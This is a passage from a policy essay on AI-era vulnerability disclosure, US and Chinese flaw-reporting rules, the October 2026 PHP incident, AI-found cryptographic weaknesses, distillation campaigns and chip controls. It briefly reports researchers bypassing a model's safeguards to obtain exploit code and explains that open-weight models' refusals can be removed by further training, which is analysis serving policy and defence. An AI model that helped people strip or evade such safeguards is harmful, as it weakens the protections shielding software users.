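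1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, one not yet publicly known, submits it to a secretariat that the NSA runs. The agency describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends disclosure or secrecy.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If one objects, specialists from the agencies concerned have seven business days to look for a compromise.
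4. If they fail, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the Commerce Department. An agency that disputes the decision can take it to the National Security Council.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker within seven business days when possible. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year.

The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* puts the public's interest in cybersecurity first. But the board that decides whether to disclose a flaw also weighs how useful it is to spies, how likely a rival is to find it and whether users would install a fix.

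Some flaws never reach the board. An agency can withhold a flaw that a company or foreign government supplied under a confidentiality agreement. In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool that unlocked a dead terrorist's iPhone but did not buy the technical details, so it had nothing to submit.

The public can't easily tell how often the government keeps a flaw secret, because the government still hasn't made that number public. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) noted that the 2017 rules promised an annual public report. The first public count appeared only in 2025, when the journalist Kim Zetter reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had gone through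 the process in earlier years.

### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report any flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. They must also repair it. Independent researchers don't have to report what they find, but they generally may not publish details before a repair exists or share information about an unpublished flaw with any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

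Some of this is normal security practice, and other governments also want early warning. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets an even shorter deadline of 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already using. Chinese companies also have to report unrepaired flaws that nobody has exploited.

*Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, provides the best evidence that these reports reach Chinese intelligence. It traced the ministry's data-sharing arrangements and found that the recipients included the Ministry of State Security and a PLA contractor. Even before the rule, Recorded Future had found that China's national flaw database, which the Ministry of State Security runs, was slow to publish serious flaws that Chinese hackers were using. After Recorded Future pointed this out, the database's managers changed the publication dates.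 Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. It thought the rule had probably contributed, though better recruits or more money could also explain the rise.

The government also enforces the rule. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in many programs, and told its American maintainers. The industry ministry then suspended its partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry.

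Nobody has publicly traced a flaw from a company's report to a break-in. The evidence shows that Chinese hackers could learn of flaws from such reports, and it would be surprising if they never did.

Flaws reported under the rule are useful to hackers only briefly, because the company that reported one is already working on a repair. They suit a quick theft better than years of hidden access. AI makes that short period more useful by speeding up the writing of exploits. Developers had typically needed 22 days to write an exploit in a set that RAND studied in 2017. In Anthropic's experiment with GLM-5.3-Flash, the model needed eight hours. Software makers have become more cautious about what they share with China. After Chinese hackers attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software in July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped giving some Chinese security companies sample exploit code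 before its repairs came out. Those companies had used the code to protect their customers, so the Chinese government's rule also made its own country's defenders less prepared.

### The chance that someone else finds it

The longer a flaw is likely to stay secret, the better the case for keeping it. If other people have a yearly chance r of finding it, the chance that they have found it within t years is

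1 − (1 − r)^t.

Two studies from 2017 give very different values for r, the share of flaws rediscovered each year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had built since 2002. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when someone else made it public, and found a rate of about 5.7 percent a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, phone software and an encryption library. They counted cases in which several people reported the same flaw, and found a rate of 15 to 20 percent a year.

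| Yearly chance (r) | Found within two years | Even odds after | Harm that makes keeping it a bad bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 11% | 12 years | 18 times the yearly benefit |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low end) | 28% | 4 years | 7 times the yearly benefit |
| 50% (assumed) | 75% | 1 year | Twice the yearly benefit |

The last column follows the rule that keeping a flaw for another year is worthwhile if the benefit b is greater than the expected harm, r times d, where d is the damage if an enemy finds it. Agencies can't measure b or d precisely, but at r = 50 percent they would need a very good reason to keep a flaw in anything that American hospitals use.

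RAND's figure is probably too low for this purpose, since it leaves out flaws that a foreign intelligence service found and kept to itself. Herr and colleagues' figure may be too high, because many people hunt for flaws in the same popular products to earn rewards. The formula is also only approximate over long periods. At 5.7 percent a year, it predicts that outsiders will find 56 percent of flaws within 14 years, but in RAND's collection they had found about 40 percent, presumably because the easy flaws are found first.

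There doesn't seem to be a comparable figure for AI systems yet, but the November test of web applications with 14 planted flaws gives a hint. DeepSeek's model found about 13 per run and Google's about 12, so at least 11 of the flaws they found must have been the same. Good models that search the same small program will find mostly the same flaws. A browser is much larger, and if it contains thousands of flaws, two models could each find a hundred with hardly any in common. Repairing one of those flaws would then do little to reduce what a rival could exploit. The security analyst Dan Geer raised this problem about human flaw-hunters in 2014, and it is still unresolved. An r of 50 percent seems plausible for simple flaws in popular software and much too high for an obscure industrial controller.

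The American lead in models could tempt officials to keep more flaws secret, because they may assume that China hasn't found a flaw that only an American laboratory's newest model can find. That assumption is safe only until a Chinese model reaches the same level, which by most estimates for hacking takes four to seven months. An agency that decides to keep a flaw may not have to reconsider for a year. That interval made sense at RAND's rate of rediscovery but looks too long now.

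The process may also be too small for the number of flaws AI can find. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, while the organisations testing Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 within months. If government agencies start finding flaws at anything like that rate, specialists won't be able to spend days discussing each one. They would have to disclose most of them automatically and debate only the exceptions, or the secret stockpile would grow by default.

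### When repairs arrive in time

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find software flaws. Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if the repair reaches users' machines before attackers work out an exploit. Cloud services are in the best position because one company controls all the machines. Attackers benefit when a product's maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting it, or when nobody remembers that a machine exists.

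In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They were also hopeful, arguing that AI gives defenders new ways to fix "weaknesses that have accumulated for years", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Many of the signatories sell the tools they recommend, but a program has a limited number of serious flaws that today's models can find. If defenders remove those flaws faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will have fewer to exploit.

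Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more pessimistic in November, warning that years of "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that finds old weaknesses. AI might also be able to write a fix for an abandoned product, but somebody would still have to install it on every machine.

### The PHP repairs of October 2026

About 70 percent of websites run on the programming language PHP. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif found two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a web server without a password. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the researchers used an AI model, but a person decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

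PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying defect for two years. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that they had not thought it urgent and had debated how to fix it without breaking other software. Researchers at the security company Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said that exploiting it took a chain of steps near the limit of what people could do, and that AI made this much easier. An intelligence agency that had worked out those steps in 2024 could have broken into a large share of the world's websites, but its own country's sites would have been just as vulnerable.

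The maintainers planned to release their repairs on 22 October. They shared the repairs with Linux distributors in advance, which is normal but means more people know about the flaws before the release. If any of those distributors was Chinese, the 2021 rule would have required it to inform the ministry within two days.

The flaws did not stay secret for as long as planned. Amazon's cloud division recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell*. Details then leaked, one company released its repair too soon, and the maintainers published theirs a day early. Attackers were scanning for vulnerable servers within hours. The NCSC advised anyone who couldn't install the repair to consider going offline. Australia's cyber agency took down its website, which carried its advice on the flaws, and London's Metropolitan Police also took its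 site down.

The researcher Kevin Beaumont, who had criticised Anthropic's report on the 2025 Chinese campaign, predicted "a mass of incidents", but three weeks later millions of attempted attacks had led to only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Most of these were through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. The first confirmed successful attack was on decoy servers belonging to the researcher Adel Karimi, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*. Other break-ins may still come to light.

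The quick repairs can't be the only thing that kept attackers out. Tom's Hardware reports that 73 percent of PHP installations were running versions that PHP no longer supports. The maintainers published code to repair some of these versions, but only for people able to build PHP themselves, and published no repairs for the oldest versions. If repairs were the only protection, attackers should have broken into many of the unsupported servers. The attack was also hard to carry out, because the attacker had to know exactly which version and build of PHP a server used. That difficulty probably protected the old servers more than anything the maintainers did, and better AI models will reduce it.

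In November the maintainers repaired 17 more flaws, seven of them critical. One, phpAfterShell, bypassed the October repair, so everyone who had updated had to do so again, according to Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu*. It didn't affect users who had already switched off a feature that tracks uploads, as the PHP team's *News Archive* (2026) had advised. PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. AI has made it easier to find flaws in their work, but they still have to agree on each repair and make sure it doesn't break millions of websites.

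### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Much of that cryptography depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. Such a weakness is a shortcut to the solution, and it affects every program that uses the same mathematics, however carefully the program was written.

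The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to publish. They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should also resist future quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods, give exact dates for the discoveries or say whether they had found the same weakness. If they had, two rival laboratories would have reached the same result within months of each other, a striking case of rediscovery.

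The public first heard about the findings on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency also told them to find and remove several other methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken these. Smout reports in *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in use.

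A patch cannot repair such a weakness, so organisations have to replace the algorithm in every program and device that uses it, which takes years. An executive order from June gives American agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest, and the British timetable is similar. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Whitehouse said that post-quantum methods already protect 70 percent of British internet traffic, so the work is further along than the deadlines suggest.

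Repairing a flaw in PHP protects a hospital from later attacks that use it, but replacing encryption, however quickly, doesn't protect messages that have already been recorded. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can. A foreign ministry that changes its encryption now could therefore still have last year's messages read.

Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither attack affected any system in use. In late November it published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards, after showing it to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. It considered those results theoretical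 too. The companies withheld their methods in December because this time the algorithms were in use. This is reasonable, but it keeps outside cryptographers from checking the claims or judging how urgent they are.

### China as a reason to slow down

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government about their progress since the summer. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (AFP, 2026) says that the *New York Times* also reported such a request and that the NSA did not immediately respond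 to questions about it.

Officials in this case used rivalry with China, usually cited as a reason to go faster, as a reason to stop, arguing that a discovery China can copy is worse than no discovery. The companies gave the more familiar answer that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

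Both arguments depend on r. If Chinese laboratories were unlikely to find the weaknesses for ten years, a pause would have provided most of the time needed to replace the algorithms. If they were a few months behind, a pause would have gained very little time, and finding the weaknesses early was worth the risk of theft. The gap in hacking ability suggests the second case, but that gap was measured with tests of software exploits, and nobody has published a similar measurement for cryptography. Officials could also have asked the companies to guard the work better without stopping it, and the companies say they have since tightened security around their most capable models.

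The general push to replace old encryption would have happened without a race, because the June deadlines were a response to quantum computers. The findings alone are enough to explain the hurry in December. Fear of China explains the request to pause and perhaps some of the secrecy, although responsible researchers would have withheld a working attack on encryption anyway.

### When one government hears first

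The companies are American, so they naturally went to Washington first. But the NSA has the same conflict of interest here as when it tests new models, because it both breaks codes and helps protect them. It may have old encrypted traffic from many countries, and it has the computing power the companies said they would need. There is no evidence that it has used the findings to read anyone's messages, but a foreign government can't rule it out. Neither the agencies nor the companies have said whether the equities board reviewed the findings. The board couldn't have kept them secret on its own, since the companies also knew them, but it could have influenced how long everyone else waited.

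European officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information, according to a Politico report summarised in Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026). The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel said he expected Europeans to get the most important information late. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that German cybersecurity authorities have not ruled out shortening their deadlines. They can't choose a sensible date without knowing which algorithms are weak and how weak they are, and they may spend scarce money replacing the wrong systems first.

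Europe had been in a similar position in the spring, when Anthropic left it out of early access to Mythos Preview. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* attributes the exclusion partly to fear of European fines and partly to declining trust between Washington and its allies. A delay matters more with encryption, because foreign agencies can keep recording messages that they will be able to read later.

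Under both the American arrangement and China's 48-hour rule, an intelligence service learns about a weakness before most of the people who depend on the affected software. The two still differ considerably. American companies report flaws voluntarily, while Chinese companies must report them, and the American government told the public within months that something was wrong. But Preneel and his colleagues depend on the NSA's goodwill as much as a foreign user of Chinese software depends on the Ministry of State Security's, and an agency's goodwill is hard for outsiders to verify.

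One remedy would be to show such findings in confidence to cryptographers from several countries, as Anthropic did with outside experts before publishing its lattice research. Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and the PHP repairs show how quickly one can happen. That risk is probably worth taking for algorithms that will take years to replace. A small group could at least tell allied governments which systems to replace first without revealing the method of attack.

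China is unlikely to join such a group. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that its security minister, Chen Yixin, had already warned in September of "vulnerability industrialization". After the December announcement, *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security*, in the state-run Global Times, argued that if a few foreign models find most of the flaws, others effectively decide when China can defend itself. It complained that American companies restrict Chinese firms' access to their best models, and that asking security questions can get an account suspended. The companies have good reason, given how Chinese hackers have used Claude, but the restrictions also shut out Chinese defenders. The newspaper wants China to build its own top-tier models for finding and repairing flaws. Chen Libo, an engineer at Shanghai Jiao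 Tong University, told the newspaper that Chinese systems still lag in finding bugs in mature, widely used software. If they catch up and Chinese companies keep releasing their models openly, defenders and attackers everywhere will have better tools.

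## How hacking capability spreads and what has been done to contain it

The costliest spread of hacking tools so far happened in 2017 and involved no AI. The tools came from the NSA.

### Government exploits that leak

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools stolen from the NSA. On 14 April 2017 it released EternalBlue, an exploit that could take over many Windows computers across a network without a password. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years. When the agency learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch a month before the exploit became public.

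Many organisations had not installed the patch by 12 May, when WannaCry began to spread. It locked a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue, the leaked American exploit, to copy itself to other machines. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. NotPetya, the Russian program that spread beyond Ukraine, followed on 27 June, less than eleven weeks after the leak. It combined EternalBlue with a tool for stealing passwords from infected machines, so it could also spread to patched machines. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

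A state can also lose an exploit by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using NSA tools by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. The group may have rebuilt them from traffic it recorded during an NSA attack. The Army's ECHOTRIBBLE project would run the same risk on a larger scale, because an agent that copies itself from device to device leaves many copies for the victim to find. The Army wants its agents to erase themselves, but the victim could recover the agent from a single copy that fails to do so.

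Agencies can guard their tools more closely, but outsiders can't judge how well they do it, and nobody has publicly identified the Shadow Brokers. Microsoft's patch is the control with the clearest results, since it stopped EternalBlue on every patched computer.

Whoever steals an AI model's files can keep using them, and no repair can prevent that. Mahmood (2026) reports that some industry insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the files of frontier models, but he gives no confirmed case. His paper, *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. CSO Online's *What happens when China’s AI catches up to Mythos?* (2026) mentions a small group that reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. That breach was less serious, because a company can cut off such access.

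### Open-weight models

The publisher of an open-weight model deliberately gives the files away. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers of protection around a model that stays on the company's servers. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, classifiers (smaller AI systems) screen the conversation and block what looks harmful, and the company analyses past use for signs of misuse. A downloaded copy has only the refusals, because the other protections run on the developer's machines. Users can remove the refusals by training the model a little further on examples of the answers they want, and the developer can't see them do it.

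A criminal group could run a model as large as GLM-5.4 on one rented server, though the hardware is expensive. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November, and its base model has 750 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. At one byte each, they take up 750 gigabytes, which fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips and about 1,130 gigabytes of memory.

Washington has mostly banned Chinese models from its own computers. On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including tools that other companies had built on its open code. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) explains that contractors must also keep DeepSeek out of their systems, and that the department's main worry was personal data reaching servers in China. That worry applies to DeepSeek's own service, but much less to a downloaded copy on a machine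 with no outside connection. The order also doesn't affect hackers.

Even organisations that want to comply may find it hard. Brad Medairy of Booz Allen Hamilton warned on CyberScoop's *Why Cybersecurity is at the heart of the US-China AI race* that corporate security chiefs are unknowingly running Chinese models that go by other names.

Congress could go further and forbid American companies to host or use Chinese open-weight models. The government could enforce such a law against cloud providers and large employers, which have a lot to lose. But attackers could download the files from a Chinese website or use copies they already have, while defenders would lose some of the cheapest tools for finding flaws. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put export controls on the files of advanced models, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues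 Compliance Guidance*. The rule exempted models whose files were already public, and no administration enforced it.

A ban can therefore keep Chinese models out of American offices, which may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it can't contain them. Only a decision made before publication can contain a model, and for Chinese models the developers and the Chinese government make that decision. American sanctions might make publishing less attractive by reducing the developers' foreign user base, but they would also give the developers less reason to care about the US government's views.

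### Distillation

Distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, can spread abilities even when the stronger model's files never leave the developer's servers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's skill without the classifiers and monitoring applied to the original.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how this works. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers bought access from resellers who run large numbers of fraudulent accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' questions with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. MiniMax accounted for most of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

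| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and Claude's grading of other answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

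The American government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies in a joint advisory. They wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and that Beijing tacitly encouraged it without directing it, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Anthropic's own count that month was nearly 200 million exchanges, about twelve times February's figure. The new count covers more companies, so it doesn't show that each one was copying more.

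China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It defended the practice as normal, said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they told their American counterparts they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific, Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports.

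The ministry is right that distillation is normal. LawAI points out in a legal commentary that Kratsios himself called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. But the ministry did not answer the more specific complaint, which concerns the use of thousands of accounts under false identities to get the data.

### How much of China's progress it explains

Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. Mahmood argues that this is mostly due to distillation, because he thinks a regular cycle of copying and release explains such a steady lag better than independent invention does. But developers would also stay a few months behind if they read American research, hired people with American experience and learned from each release what is possible. The steady lag is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies follow American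 ones, but it does little to show how they do it.

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation does improve models, but by a shrinking amount. Copied answers help most early in post-training, when developers show a model roughly a million worked examples. Most later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developers' software rewards good results. That stage takes far more work and has grown. Lambert adds that copying the strongest model often doesn't give the best results, and that DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude were too few to matter much.

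The numbers support him on DeepSeek, whose 150,000 exchanges are about a seventh of one such set of examples. They don't support the same conclusion about MiniMax, which collected enough for a dozen sets. He is probably also right that Fable 5, Anthropic's model of June 2026, contributed little to Moonshot's Kimi K3, even though the advisory listed it among the models Moonshot had copied. Fable 5 was available for only three days in June and again from 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out in July. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in its architecture.

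Better evidence of how much Chinese laboratories rely on distillation came in November, after American companies had made copying harder. Z.ai missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, its next large model, that month, partly because of those safeguards, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The safeguards also slowed Moonshot. These delays suggest that distillation matters, but Z.ai's release of GLM-5.4 the same week suggests that it accounts for only part of the laboratories' progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* had predicted roughly this, a temporary setback that hurts independent laboratories more than big technology companies with their own data.

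Distillation probably contributes to hacking capability indirectly. Claude's safeguards block many requests for exploits, so it is a poor source of worked examples of break-ins. But a hacking agent needs the skills in Anthropic's table, such as coding and using tools over many steps. A developer can copy those skills and then give its own model hacking tasks to practise on, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Blocking distillation would make that developer start from a weaker model, but would not stop it from training the model on hacking tasks.

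### Tools that defenders and criminals share

A model needs software around it before it can attack anything, and that software spreads too. Villager, a penetration testing framework from a Chinese group called Cyberspike, connects DeepSeek's models to a standard collection of hacking tools. A user can describe a goal in ordinary language and let the model choose the steps. In September 2025, researchers at the American company Straiker reported that Villager had been downloaded more than 10,000 times in about two months from the public library of Python software. The download count does not identify the users, many of whom may have been security testers or simply curious.

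The older case of Cobalt Strike shows that a control on such tools can work. Fortra, an American company, sells it to security testers, but criminals used pirated copies for years. Fortra and Microsoft got court orders against the servers running those copies, and police in several countries took down hundreds more in 2024. Fortra later reported that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80 percent in two years. It had an interest in reporting success, but it could at least distinguish paying customers from people using pirated copies.

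Nobody can make that distinction for free software such as Villager or ARTEX. The library can delete the package, but copies remain. Export controls don't help much either. Forty-two countries, including the United States, coordinate controls on intrusion software through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but China is not a member and the controls exempt software that is already public. Villager would probably exist without any rivalry over AI, since a tool that automates a tester's work is an obvious product. The FBI's warnings about ARTEX may be the most practical response, because defenders can learn from them what these tools look for.

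### Chip controls up to November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. These controls limit who can train a powerful model, so they act earlier than the measures against published models or copied answers. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips began renting them. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand imported large numbers of American chips and provided the computing power over the internet, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

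On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company with headquarters in China or about twenty other countries, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". For a single chip this is

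trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. The limit is therefore equal to about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading a training run across several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Shipments to Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia now need licences too, but American companies that file reports are exempt.

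The legal basis for restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that it had asked Congress for a law letting it regulate the practice. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, but a court might disagree.

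The rule could still slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot rents most of its training capacity abroad, and expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of it, The Business Times' sources said. Some simple arithmetic shows what that would mean for the gap. If a new model is g months behind on the day of its release, and its successor appears T months later, the average lag over the period is

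g + T/2.

If g is four months, the average lag is seven months with a six-month interval and ten months with a twelve-month interval. The formula assumes that American models improve steadily and describes only one developer. Several Chinese companies releasing models at different times would leave a smaller gap than any one of them would alone.

The rule does very little to restrict the use of models that already exist. One server with eight chips, enough to run a model the size of GLM-5.4, is about one percent of the limit. A gang or an intelligence service could run dozens of copies without anyone needing a licence.

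### Refusing access to American models

In April 2026 a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic staff at a conference in Singapore and urged the company to give Beijing access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic refused. The request was unofficial, but La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* reports that such conversations often prepare the way for formal diplomacy and that the episode alarmed officials at the White House's National Security Council.

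The refusal kept the model from Chinese intelligence for a while. By August the downloadable GLM-5.3 was about as good at building browser exploits, so for that skill the delay was around four months. Those months helped organisations that were repairing their software with Mythos Preview. As a compromise, China Books Review's *Before parity* proposed that Anthropic's engineers test the software of certain important Chinese companies, without handing over the model, in return for Chinese restraint. This would have fixed flaws that criminals could use. But it would also have required Chinese banks or telephone companies to show their code to an American firm that shares information with its government, and it is hard to imagine Beijing allowing that.

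The US government's own attempt to control access ended up cutting off all users. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using either model, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

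The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. It said that several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If it is correct, the government was denying foreigners an ability that a Chinese company already offered.

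On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The suspension produced a somewhat better safeguard, but it left all users, including defenders, without the model for nearly three weeks. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the suspension also led OpenAI to limit the release of its next model and raised doubts about whether export controls can lawfully govern access to AI.

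The order treated a British nurse and a Chinese intelligence officer alike, so fear of China poorly explains it. The race argument seems to have mattered more when the government lifted the order. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that approving Fable 5 would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Critics had complained that the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. Customers who have downloaded a model also don't have to worry that a government will switch it off, and Thorbecke (2026), in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, wrote that Chinese companies could now advertise their models as more reliable as well as cheaper.

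### Buying time or speeding up self-reliance

Supporters of controls can point to November 2026, when two leading Chinese developers fell behind schedule or expected to. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because collecting and using millions of answers also takes advanced chips. It says people who overlook distillation see Chinese models catching up and wrongly conclude that the controls have failed. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. With a shortage that severe, cutting off rented chips would probably make a difference.

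Opponents reply that each restriction gives Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. Moonshot, which had preferred to rent computing power abroad, now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

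There is also evidence that Beijing wants to make its own chips whatever Washington does. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they may buy under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this was because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy, and loosening them now might not slow it much.

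The two sides disagree partly because they are considering different periods. Controls slow Chinese developers now, while any gain in self-reliance comes later, perhaps after 2027. Someone who expects the next two years to be the most dangerous should accept that trade-off, but someone who expects a contest lasting decades might not. For hacking, the delay helps mainly if defenders use it to repair old software. A government that gains three months through a chip rule but leaves its cyber defence agency short of staff wastes part of the benefit.

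Bessent also said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against hackers using dangerous Chinese models, but a longer lead would not disable models they already have.

### Who gains most from the spread

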